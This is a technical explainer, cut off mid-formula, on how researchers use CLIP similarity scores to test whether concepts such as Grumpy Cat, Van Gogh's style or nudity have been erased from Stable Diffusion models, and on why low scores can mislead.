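# CLIP-based scores as evidence of concept erasure in image generators

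## What are CLIP, zero-shot classification and concept erasure?

Concept erasure means editing a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, artistic style or character. Such models learn from images scraped from the web, so they can reproduce copyrighted styles, explicit material and private or sensitive images. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) give this as the reason for removing concepts. Most erasure methods adjust the model's existing weights, because retraining it without the offending images is too expensive to repeat for every complaint.

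After erasing a concept, researchers have to check that the generator no longer produces it, which can mean looking through hundreds or thousands of images. Many researchers automate this check with OpenAI's CLIP, a pair of neural networks released in January 2021 that together rate how well an image matches a text. If CLIP gives images generated from the prompt "a photo of Grumpy Cat" a low score for the words "Grumpy Cat", the researchers count the erasure as a success. The most widely studied image generators also use CLIP's text network to process the user's prompt.

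### CLIP's two encoders and their training

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. It has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They trained them so that an image's vector would be closer in direction to its own caption's vector than to other captions' vectors.

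Cosine similarity measures this agreement in direction. For an image vector $v$ and a text vector $c$ it is

$$\cos(v,c)=\frac{v\cdot c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The lengths of the vectors drop out.

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. The encoders turn each batch into $N$ image vectors and $N$ text vectors, and the program computes the cosine of every image with every caption. Of these $N^2$ values, $N$ belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. The training objective, or loss, is

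$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,s\cos(v_i,c_i)}}{\sum_{j}e^{\,s\cos(v_i,c_j)}}+\log\frac{e^{\,s\cos(v_i,c_i)}}{\sum_{j}e^{\,s\cos(v_j,c_i)}}\right]$$

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for image $i$ from the $N$ captions in the batch, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for caption $i$. Training lowers $L$ by raising the cosines of true pairs relative to those of mismatched pairs. The loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so adding the same amount to every cosine in the batch would not change it. The objective therefore doesn't require a good match to have a cosine near 1, and in practice good matches have cosines far below 1.

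The factor $s$ is the logit scale. The training procedure learns it along with the weights, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100.

CLIP exists in several versions, named after their image encoders. ViT-B/32 is a "base"-size vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and combines information from them through a stack of layers. Its patches are 32 pixels wide, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 7 by 7 grid, and its output vectors have 512 numbers. ViT-L/14 is larger, uses patches 14 pixels wide and outputs 768 numbers. Other organisations have trained their own versions, such as the OpenCLIP series. Each version has its own vector space and typical range of cosines, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the scorer, the CLIP model that produced it.

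The text encoder is also a transformer. It splits a text into at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each. Each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. CLIP therefore represents the whole text with the vector for the marker that closes it, since every other token in the text comes before that marker. CLIP then multiplies this vector by a learned matrix. This multiplication, called the projection, moves the vector into the space that texts share with images.

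### Zero-shot classification

A trained CLIP model can sort pictures into categories it wasn't specifically trained to sort. The user puts each category into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", then runs the sentences through the text encoder and the picture through the image encoder. The picture gets the label whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. According to the readme of OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository, the method matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures used to train ResNet-50.

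The cosines can also become probabilities. With labels $1,\dots,K$, the probability of label $k$ is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{\,s\cos(v,c_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\,s\cos(v,c_j)}}$$

OpenAI's example code sets the logit scale to 100, which turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. In one of the readme's examples, the user offers the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" for an image, and CLIP gives "a diagram" 99.3 per cent and each animal less than half a per cent. Working backwards through the formula gives "a diagram" a cosine lead of about 0.055 over the runner-up. In another example, which uses a photograph from CIFAR-100 (a collection of small pictures in 100 classes), "snake" gets 65 per cent and "turtle" 12 per cent from a cosine difference of about 0.017. With only two labels, a cosine lead of 0.01 is enough for 73 per cent.

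The scale changes how decisive the result looks, but not which label ranks first. The probabilities always sum to one over the labels offered, so some label ranks first even when the picture shows none of them.

### The CLIP score

A simpler use of CLIP drops the competing labels and reports the similarity between one image and one text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed this as a way to rate automatic image captions. Until then most measures compared a machine's caption with reference captions written by people, which are expensive to collect. Theirs needs only the picture and the caption:

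$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

Hessel and colleagues used ViT-B/32 and put "A photo depicts" before each caption, which slightly improved agreement with human ratings. They multiplied the cosines by 2.5 to make the scores easier to read. The raw cosines in their data ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, with none negative, so the scaled scores run from about 0 to 1. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out that the theoretical maximum is 2.5, though no real picture and caption come close. Hessel and colleagues warn that the factor suits only ViT-B/32, since larger CLIP models may have a different spread of cosines.

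The score worked well for rating captions of everyday photographs. On a set of 17,000 expert ratings, its rank correlation with the experts was 51.2 (100 is perfect agreement), against 50.1 for the best earlier measure, which relied on human reference captions. It did badly on news photographs, where captions often name people and occasions that the picture alone cannot confirm. It matched people's preferences in 65 per cent of caption pairs there, against 93 per cent for an older measure based on references. Researchers who study erasure use the score to compare pictures rather than captions. They hold the text fixed, for example at "Grumpy Cat", and check whether a new set of pictures matches it less well than the old set did.

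Papers print the same quantity on different scales, often under the same name.

| Convention | Formula | How a cosine of 0.26 appears |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | $\cos(c,v)$ | 0.26 |
| Cosine times 100 | $100\times\cos(c,v)$ | 26 |
| CLIPScore as Hessel and colleagues defined it | $2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),0)$ | 0.65 |

So 0.26 in one paper and 26 in another are the same result, and a drop "from 31 to 26" is 0.05 in cosine. The 100 in the second row equals the logit scale, and OpenAI's code multiplies cosines by that scale before returning them.

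### How a prompt enters Stable Diffusion

Much of the work on erasure edits Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to reduce the computation needed to generate images. The model works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a latent of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. Generation starts with a latent of random noise. A denoising network called the U-Net estimates the noise, the sampling program removes some of it, and the two steps repeat, typically dozens of times. A decoder then turns the finished latent into a picture.

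The prompt steers the U-Net at every step. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, published by the research group behind the first version, the model uses the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, with its weights fixed during training. The encoder's output reaches the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y)$$

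In this formula, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's internal representation of it, $\tau(y)$ is the list of token vectors for the prompt $y$, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each location in the picture produces a query (a row of $Q$), and each token of the prompt produces a key and a value. The layer compares a location's query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A patch of the latent that is turning into fur can thus take most of its information from the token "cat". In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the text enters the U-Net only through the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, so they are a natural place to edit.

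A further step, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the prompt's influence. The U-Net estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\Phi(z_t,c)=\Phi(z_t,\varnothing)+\alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(z_t,c)-\Phi(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr),\qquad \alpha>1$$

where $c$ now stands for the encoded prompt and $\varnothing$ for an empty one.

Stable Diffusion 1.x and a CLIP score computed with ViT-L/14 use the same text transformer but take different outputs from it. The U-Net receives an unprojected vector of 768 numbers for each of the 77 token positions. The CLIP score uses only the vector from the closing marker, after projection into the space shared with images. Stable Diffusion does not use CLIP's image encoder to generate the picture.

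Later versions of Stable Diffusion use different text encoders. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, list OpenCLIP ViT-H for versions 2.0 and 2.1. Their own model, SDXL, combines the token vectors of CLIP ViT-L with those of the much larger OpenCLIP ViT-bigG. It also feeds the U-Net a single pooled vector from ViT-bigG, whereas the 1.x models do not use a pooled vector.

### Erasing a concept

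An erasure method takes the original model and a target concept, the thing to be erased, and produces an erased model. It must also define what the erased model should draw when prompted for the target. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) have the user choose an anchor concept, which should be similar to the target or a broader category containing it. The anchor is "cat" for Grumpy Cat and "painting" for a Van Gogh painting. After a successful erasure, the prompt "a photo of Grumpy Cat" produces a picture of an ordinary cat.

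Their method, Concept Ablation, shows how this works in practice. The researchers had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 pictures from them with the original model, and then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. During training the program adds noise to one of these pictures and runs the U-Net on it twice, once with the anchor prompt $c$ and once with the target prompt $c^*$. The loss is the gap between the two noise estimates:

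$$L=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w_t\,\lVert\,\text{sg}(\hat\Phi(x_t,c,t))-\hat\Phi(x_t,c^*,t)\,\rVert\,\bigr]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $\hat\Phi$ is the U-Net being trained and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training holds the anchor's estimate fixed and moves only the target's estimate towards it. A second loss term trains the model on ordinary cat pictures with ordinary cat prompts. Without it, the edit could also damage "cat", since the word is part of "Grumpy Cat". The procedure takes about five minutes per concept.

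Kumari and colleagues tried the edit in three places: the key and value matrices of cross-attention, the whole U-Net, and the text embedding inside the text encoder. Changing only the embedding removed Grumpy Cat when the prompt used the exact name, but a small misspelling brought the cat back. Editing cross-attention was more robust to misspellings.

Other methods differ in where they make the change and how they compute it. Besides Concept Ablation, four recur in evaluations, and Kim and Qi describe them in these terms:

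- ESD fine-tunes the U-Net, either in its cross-attention layers or in the remaining ones, until its noise estimate for the target concept matches a replacement estimate; classifier-free guidance supplies the training signal.
- UCE (Unified Concept Editing) rewrites the cross-attention matrices with a direct formula instead of a training run, and can handle several concepts at once.
- MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) combines such a rewriting of cross-attention with adapters, small added sets of weights, and removes up to 100 concepts.
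- SPM trains a very light, one-dimensional adapter for a concept, which users can carry over from one diffusion model to another.

The direct formula in UCE and its relatives solves a least-squares problem. If $e_{\text{target}}$ and $e_{\text{anchor}}$ are the text encoder's vectors for the two concepts and $W_0$ is the original key or value matrix, the method looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

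$$\lVert W e_{\text{target}}-W_0\,e_{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2$$

together with terms that keep $W$ close to $W_0$ for everything else. The text encoder still produces its old vector for "Van Gogh", but the edited matrix now maps that vector to roughly the key or value that "painting" used to have.

Other methods leave the U-Net unchanged and retrain or edit the CLIP text encoder, so that it maps the target's prompt to vectors like those of a harmless prompt. Kim and Qi consider it an advantage that such an encoder can be used in any other generator with the same CLIP model. Some methods change no weights and instead intervene during image generation, for instance by altering the guidance step or filtering the prompt's vectors before they reach the U-Net.

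## How do researchers turn CLIP into a test for an erased concept?

Whatever the erasure method, researchers start a CLIP-based test by prompting the model for the erased concept, generating a batch of images and running each one through CLIP. Papers differ in which texts they compare with each image and in how they turn the cosine similarities into a result.

To see the differences, suppose a model with Grumpy Cat erased generates an image for the prompt "a photo of Grumpy Cat", and CLIP gives the image a cosine similarity of 0.24 with the text "Grumpy Cat", 0.25 with "cat" and 0.18 with "dog".

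### Similarity to the target's name

The simplest recipe averages the CLIP score between the images and the target's name. For $n$ images with vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$, it is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(v_i,c_{\text{target}})$$

and a lower score counts as a more successful erasure. The invented image contributes 0.24 to this average, which a paper might print as 24 or 0.60.

Kumari and colleagues used this method to evaluate Concept Ablation. They generated 200 images for each target from 10 prompts. ChatGPT wrote the prompts for characters such as Grumpy Cat, and the researchers wrote the prompts for styles by captioning real pictures in each style. They took the same measurement for misspelled prompts and for related concepts that the edit should leave alone, such as other breeds of cat. They compared images of each related concept with that concept's own name, so a higher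 score is better for those images.

This recipe has to detect small differences. In *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their method, ErasePro, on six targets, including Nemo, for which the anchor was "fish". The average score for the target's name fell from 0.775 with the original model to 0.667 with the erased ones. Those values are too high to be raw cosines for real pictures, so they are probably cosines multiplied by 2.5. If so, erasure lowered the cosine by only about 0.04.

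### Similarity to the prompt

Some researchers compare the image with the full prompt instead of the bare name. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this for artistic styles. They generate 100 images from the prompt "a painting in the style of Van Gogh", do the same for Picasso and Monet, and average the CLIP scores between each artist's images and the prompt. For Van Gogh, the average ranged from 20.1 for ESD to 25.0 for Concept Ablation, and their own method, OCE, scored 21.1.

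The sentence's vector reflects every word in it, including "painting", so an image that has lost the Van Gogh style but is still a painting keeps some of its similarity to the sentence. A model that has stopped following the prompt could get a lower score than one that removed only the style. The effect should be larger for longer prompts, where the target is a smaller part of the text.

A variant of this method scores the rest of the prompt separately. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of ten erasure methods, uses two versions of each test prompt, one with the target and one without it. For example, the erased model receives "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger", and CLIP compares the resulting image with "eating a burger". The paper calls this the in-prompt CLIP score. A high score is good because it means the model still drew the rest of what the user asked for.

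This score was lower than the ordinary CLIP score on harmless prompts for every method they tested. The pattern held when they used the shortened prompts for both measurements. In one of their examples, a method called SDD removed both Iron Man and the fireworks from a lakeside scene. The in-prompt score would reflect the missing fireworks, but it doesn't measure whether Iron Man is gone.

### A choice between target and anchor

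A score averaged over images doesn't give the number of images that still show the target. To get a count, a researcher can offer CLIP two labels, the target and the anchor, and record which has the higher cosine:

$$\text{CLIP accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\cos(v_i,c_{\text{target}})>\cos(v_i,c_{\text{anchor}})\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of images that CLIP assigns to the target. Kumari and colleagues used this as their second measure, on the same 200 images. The invented image counts as erased because 0.24 is below 0.25.

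The anchor is a natural competing label because it is what the erased model should now draw. It is also usually similar to the erased concept, which makes the classification harder. For example, CLIP has to distinguish Grumpy Cat from cats in general, which is harder than distinguishing it from dogs. Some erasure methods have no anchor, so the recipe doesn't provide a second label for them. This appears to be why Chen and colleagues mark CLIP accuracy as not applicable for two versions of ESD.

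In their results, the two measures also rank UCE and ErasePro differently. Across the six targets, UCE's images had a lower similarity to the target's name than ErasePro's, 0.657 against 0.667, so by that measure UCE erased the targets more thoroughly. But when CLIP had to choose between the target's name and the anchor's, it assigned 14.8 per cent of UCE's images to the target and none of ErasePro's. That choice depends only on the difference between the two similarities, and ErasePro's images matched the anchor's name better, at 0.767 against 0.737.

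A small change in the gap between the target and anchor scores can sharply change how many images CLIP assigns to the target. When Chen and colleagues erased "naked" with the anchor "clothed", images from Concept Ablation scored an average of 0.738 for the target and 0.731 for the anchor, and CLIP assigned 64 per cent of them to the target. ErasePro's images scored 0.721 and 0.739, and CLIP assigned none of them to the target. If the scores are again cosines times 2.5, the average gap differed by only 0.01 in cosine between the two methods.

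### A probability over two labels

Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, use the same two labels but report a probability for the target instead of a yes or no. Espresso is an image filter, itself built on CLIP, which they compare with seven methods that edit the generator. They define CLIP accuracy for an image as

$$p_{\text{target}}=\frac{e^{\cos(v,c_{\text{target}})}}{e^{\cos(v,c_{\text{target}})}+e^{\cos(v,c_{\text{anchor}})}}$$

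For characters and celebrities, the second label is a broader category, such as "robot" for R2D2 or "woman" for Taylor Swift. For general concepts, it is an opposite, such as "peaceful" for violence or "clean" for nudity. The researchers tried several candidate opposites on a separate set of images and dropped "clothed" because it made the filter block acceptable pictures that showed only a little skin.

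The printed formula has no logit scale. The table gives the result for the invented image with and without a scale of 100, for different sets of labels.

| Labels offered | Label CLIP ranks first | Probability of "Grumpy Cat", logit scale 100 | Probability of "Grumpy Cat", no logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Grumpy Cat", "cat" | "cat" | 0.27 | 0.4975 |
| "Grumpy Cat", "dog" | "Grumpy Cat" | 0.998 | 0.515 |
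| "Grumpy Cat", "cat", "dog" | "cat" | 0.27 | 0.339 |

Changing the competing label can reverse the result. The same image, with the same similarity to "Grumpy Cat", counts as a successful erasure when the competing label is "cat" and as a near-certain failure when it is "dog". Adding "dog" to a list that already contains "cat" makes almost no difference, because the closest competitor dominates the sum.

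The logit scale also affects the result when a researcher averages probabilities over many images. Suppose all 200 test images had the same cosines as the invented one, and the labels were "Grumpy Cat" and "cat". Counting first-ranked labels would give a CLIP accuracy of 0 per cent, averaging the scaled probabilities would give 27 per cent, and averaging without the scale would give almost 50 per cent. Das and colleagues colour their results green below 25 per cent, blue from 25 to 50 and red above 50, so a batch in which "cat" ranks first for every image could still be coloured blue.

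Their published figures cannot come from the formula exactly as printed. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without a scale factor the probability cannot fall below $1/(1+e^{2})$, or about 0.12. For cosines between 0 and 0.4, the usual range for real pictures, the minimum is about 0.40. Yet they report 0.00 for Brad Pitt and 0.03 for Elon Musk. Their formula for the filter does include the factor of 100, and the evaluation may include it too. The figures could also be shares of images instead of average probabilities. Anyone who wants to reproduce or compare them would have to check the evaluation code.

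The wording of a label matters as well as the choice of competitor. Das and colleagues found that Espresso worked badly on ordinary images when the target label was "Nemo", which they attributed to the name's ambiguity. Nemo is a fish in one story and a ship's captain in another. Their measure of how well the filter preserved acceptable images, where 1 is best, was 0.37 with "Nemo" and, on a validation set, 0.97 with "Nemo fish".

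### A choice among ten classes

For everyday objects, researchers can take the competing labels from an existing dataset. Sun and colleagues use CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They make ten erased models, each without one class, and have each model generate 200 images from "a photo of the" followed by the name of the erased class. CLIP then classifies the images, presumably by choosing among the ten class names:

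$$\hat k_i=\arg\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,10\}}\cos(v_i,c_k)$$

The accuracy on the erased class, $\text{Acc}_e$, is the share of images for which $\hat k_i$ is that class. Each model also generates 200 images for each of the nine other classes, which gives a second accuracy, $\text{Acc}_s$, that should stay high. The researchers combine the two in a harmonic mean:

$$H_o=\frac{2}{(1-\text{Acc}_e)^{-1}+(\text{Acc}_s)^{-1}}$$

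This average is low if either part is low. The original model draws airplanes and everything else correctly, so it scores 7.6 per cent for erasing airplanes, compared with 95.9 per cent for OCE.

In this method, the dataset determines how close the other labels are to the target. If the nine other labels each had a cosine of 0.18 with the invented image, "Grumpy Cat" would get a probability of 0.98. If "cat" replaced one of the nine, that probability would fall to 0.27.

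The anchor may also be missing from the list. When Sun and colleagues erase "cat", their anchor is "dog", which is one of the ten classes, so an image of a dog has a correct label. When they erase "airplane", the anchor is "sky", which is not on the list. CLIP must still assign one of the ten labels to a picture of an empty sky, and "airplane" may well be the closest.

Averaged over the first five classes, $\text{Acc}_e$ was 98.1 per cent for the original model, 8.3 for MACE and 4.6 for OCE. For Concept Ablation it was 97.7, which would mean that the method erased almost nothing. Chen and colleagues had reported 28.7 per cent for Concept Ablation on their six targets, using the two-way choice. The two percentages don't contradict each other and can't be compared as measurements of the method's strength, because the targets, anchors and competing labels all differed.

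The CIFAR-10 figures may not be counts. A share of 200 images has to be a multiple of 0.5%, but OCE's result for airplanes is 6.89. The figures may be average probabilities, which the logit scale also affects.

### Fixed thresholds

A researcher can also get a yes or no for each image without any competing label, by setting a cut-off $\Gamma$ for the cosine:

$$\text{target present}\iff\cos(v,c_{\text{target}})>\Gamma$$

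The invented image counts as free of Grumpy Cat at a threshold of 0.265, but would count as showing him at 0.23. Das and colleagues give the same rule for the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, following other researchers' hypothesis about how that filter works.

The rule doesn't require an anchor, but the researcher has to choose a threshold. A threshold that suits one scorer may not suit another. Typical cosines also differ between texts, and Das and colleagues describe the Stable Diffusion filter as having a separate threshold for each unwanted concept. A study that applies a single threshold to every target assumes that a cosine of 0.265 means the same thing for "parachute" as for "Van Gogh". Researchers have to test how well such a threshold works against people's judgements.

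### Scores rescaled to the lowest and highest in a pool

Ren and colleagues face a different problem. They want to show results for six categories of concept in one chart, and for five of them they have detection rates between 0 and 1. For art styles they have only a CLIP score, whose values all fall in a narrow range. They therefore stretch that range:

$$\tilde S=\frac{S-\min(S)}{\max(S)-\min(S)}$$

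The lowest score in the pool becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so every rescaled value depends on the other scores in the pool. If the other scores run from 0.16 to 0.32, the invented image's 0.24 becomes 0.5. If they run from 0.22 to 0.32, it becomes 0.2, and if they run from 0.16 to 0.26, it becomes 0.8. Adding one unusually bad method would make all the others look better.

A rescaled score also doesn't mean the same thing as the detection rates next to it. A detection rate of 0.2 means that a classifier found the target in a fifth of the images, while a rescaled score of 0.2 means that the similarity lies a fifth of the way from the lowest to the highest score in the pool. With that rescaled score, the target could be visible in all of the images or none. Ren and colleagues name the metric for art styles as a possible limitation of their benchmark.

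### Why researchers choose CLIP

All these methods need only the name of a concept, so a researcher can switch from testing for Snoopy to testing for Salvador Dalí by changing one line of text. Das and colleagues prefer CLIP to separate classifiers for this reason, and also because many generators already contain CLIP.

The alternative is to build a detector for each kind of concept. Unsafe Diffusion, a filter that Das and colleagues use for comparison, is a small network that takes CLIP's image vectors as input. It was trained on 776 labelled images and covers only a handful of categories, such as nudity and violence. Ren and colleagues had to train two classifiers of their own, one for copyrighted characters and one for objects.

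Some popular erasure targets have ready-made detectors. NudeNet finds exposed body parts, the GIPHY Celebrity Detector recognises famous faces, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognises a thousand kinds of object. Most artistic styles and fictional characters have no such detector, but CLIP can at least produce a score for them.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use CLIP to different extents. Chen and colleagues closely follow the 2023 evaluation of Concept Ablation. They generate 200 images from 10 prompts for each concept and evaluate them with the CLIP score and the two-way choice. They add NudeNet for prompts that may lead to nudity without mentioning it. Sun and colleagues use CLIP for objects and styles, but the GIPHY detector for celebrities and NudeNet for nudity.

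In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use classifiers rather than CLIP to measure how completely a method has erased its target. Each of their four target objects (church, garbage truck, parachute and tench, a freshwater fish) counts as present if it is the top prediction of an ImageNet ResNet-50. Van Gogh's style counts as present if it is among the top ten predictions of a separate artist classifier.

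They also ask Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. They do this only for five objects that the erasure should leave intact, such as apples and bicycles.

| | Objects and characters | Art styles | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | ResNet-50 classifiers | Rescaled CLIP score | NudeNet |
| Chen and colleagues | CLIP score, two-way choice | CLIP score, two-way choice | CLIP score, two-way choice, NudeNet |
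| Sun and colleagues | CLIP, ten classes | CLIP score with the prompt | NudeNet |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Artist classifier | NudeNet |

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 are too few to establish how common each recipe is. They do show that some evaluations still use CLIP to test for the erased concept, while others have replaced it with dedicated detectors.

Li and colleagues instead use the CLIP score to check that the erased model still follows ordinary prompts. They generate images for 200 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions, and compare each image with its caption. Higher scores indicate a closer match. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 25.75, and their own method, CeFlune, scores 24.57. According to the detectors, another method, SAeUron, removed every target from every test image, but it scored 14.07 on the ordinary captions.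 A detector will find no parachute in an image that the edit has ruined, so an erasure rate needs to be accompanied by a measure of how well the model follows ordinary prompts.

Researchers who use dedicated detectors also have to choose a threshold. Li and colleagues count an image as nude when NudeNet's score for an exposed body part is above 0.45, while Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6. Detectors can also fail to find the concept in the original model's images, which gives that model an erasure rate above zero. Li and colleagues kept only prompts for which the detector had found the target in all five trial images, yet ResNet-50 failed to rank "tench" first in 32 per cent of the original model's test images.

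## What does a low CLIP score show?

*Set You Straight* (2025) tests erasure on 100 artists whose styles the model should lose and 100 whose styles it should keep. It follows the usual practice of treating a lower CLIP score for the erased artists as a sign of more effective removal.

Very different pictures can get a low CLIP score. Suppose a researcher erases the Eiffel Tower from a model, prompts it for "a photo of the Eiffel Tower" and gets a low score. At least four things could have happened.

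| Explanation | What the image might show | Is the tower gone? | Does the image fit the rest of the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is gone | A Paris street, or some other tower | Yes | Yes |
| The image is unrelated to the prompt | A bowl of soup | Yes | No |
| The image is damaged | Noise, or an empty background | Yes | No |
| The target is present but drawn unusually | The tower's ironwork from directly below | No | Yes |

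The top row is the only good outcome for someone who wants to erase the tower and keep a working generator. Unrelated and damaged images also lack the tower, but a model that produces them has lost more than the target concept. In the bottom row, the erasure has failed, but the CLIP score is low anyway.

This kind of damage does occur. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024), by Anh Bui, Long Vuong and colleagues, describes a run that erased five objects at once, using an empty prompt as the replacement for all of them. As training went on, the pictures for "garbage truck" and "cassette player" turned into the same background-like image.

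*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. The researchers erased 25 objects at once with UCE and tested the result with an image classifier instead of CLIP. Erasure was perfect by this measure, since the erased object was never among the classifier's top five guesses. But the classifier also recognised the intended object in only 0.1 per cent of images of the 75 objects that the model should still have drawn, against 96.8 per cent for the original model. In the same paper, erasing only five objects with UCE lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 26.4 to 21.4. A model whose images match all prompts less well will also tend to get a lower CLIP score for the erased concept.

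It is harder to measure how often an unusual drawing of the target gets a low score, because people have to look at the pictures. One classifier's results show how a recogniser can miss an object. It ranked "cassette player" first in only 5.4 per cent of the images that unedited Stable Diffusion generated from prompts for a cassette player, but in the top five in 96.6 per cent. The object was probably there in most of them, and the classifier ranked a related label higher.

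### The Eiffel Tower comparison

Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, found a case in which the lowest score came from unrelated pictures. They erased "Eiffel Tower" from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ESD, SPM, UCE and their own method, which adjusts the text encoder using four photographs of the target. They then generated ten images for each of a small set of template prompts and averaged the CLIP scores, and did the same for two landmarks that the edit should not have affected.

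| Model | "Eiffel Tower" | "Tokyo Tower" | "Triumphal arch" | Sample images for "Eiffel Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.256 | 0.283 | 0.286 | The Eiffel Tower |
| ESD | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.274 | Unrelated to the prompt |
| SPM | 0.190 | 0.277 | 0.283 | Unrelated to the prompt |
| UCE | 0.213 | 0.241 | 0.284 | Views of Paris |
| Fuchi and Takagi's method | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.281 | A different tower |

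Fuchi and Takagi judged from the sample images that every method had removed the Eiffel Tower, although the usual reading of the CLIP scores ranks ESD first by a wide margin and UCE last. UCE, which had "Paris" as its anchor, drew the city, and their own method drew a different tower. Either image has more in common with the words "Eiffel Tower" than an unrelated scene does, so it gets a higher score, even though most users would probably prefer it. ESD also caused the largest drop for "Tokyo Tower", which fits the idea that its edit removed more than the target.

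Fuchi and Takagi concluded that the CLIP score is not an appropriate way to evaluate concept erasure, but they were defending their own method, which did worse on that score than ESD and SPM. They also judged from a few printed images, without independent raters or a count of how many images still showed the tower. Some of the unprinted images in their average may still have contained it. Their "Monet style" table is also unreliable, because it gives ESD exactly the same three scores as the original model, although they describe ESD's images as photorealistic when the prompt asked for a painting.

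Their objection doesn't depend on their method being the best. It requires only that pictures without the Eiffel Tower can still resemble the phrase to different degrees. If they can, differences between scores can reflect what replaced the tower as well as whether it is gone.

Fuchi and Takagi also suggest a different standard for success, a model retrained from scratch without any pictures of the target. Such a model could still draw towers, and might well draw one when asked for the Eiffel Tower. Its score would then be above the minimum, and an erased model that scored far lower would have lost too much. They lacked the resources to train one, so nobody knows what the right score for "Eiffel Tower" would be.

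### Why the scale has no natural zero

CLIP's training constrains only the differences between cosines, so unrelated pictures and texts can have a cosine well above 0. This makes the scores harder to interpret.

Unrelated images have no single CLIP score. In the Eiffel Tower comparison, ESD's images averaged 0.111 and SPM's averaged 0.190, although Fuchi and Takagi called both sets completely unrelated. The difference of 0.079 is larger than the drop of 0.066 from the original model to SPM.

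Similarity between CLIP's text vectors has no obvious zero point either. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* lists the similarities between eight body parts and four short texts. The lowest is 0.472, and "armpits" and "a photo", which have little to do with each other, score 0.477. In another comparison, an empty prompt was closer to "nudity" than any other text tested except "naked". An empty text describes nothing, so this closeness can't come from shared meaning.

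Scores before erasure also vary between concepts. The original model scored higher for "Tokyo Tower" (0.283) than for "Eiffel Tower" (0.256), although Fuchi and Takagi noticed that its Tokyo Tower had the wrong shape. To interpret a score of 0.19, a reader would need to know how the original model's images, and images without the target, score for the same text.

*Set You Straight* supplies a reference point by subtracting one group's average from the other's:

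$$H_a=\text{CLIP}_p-\text{CLIP}_e$$

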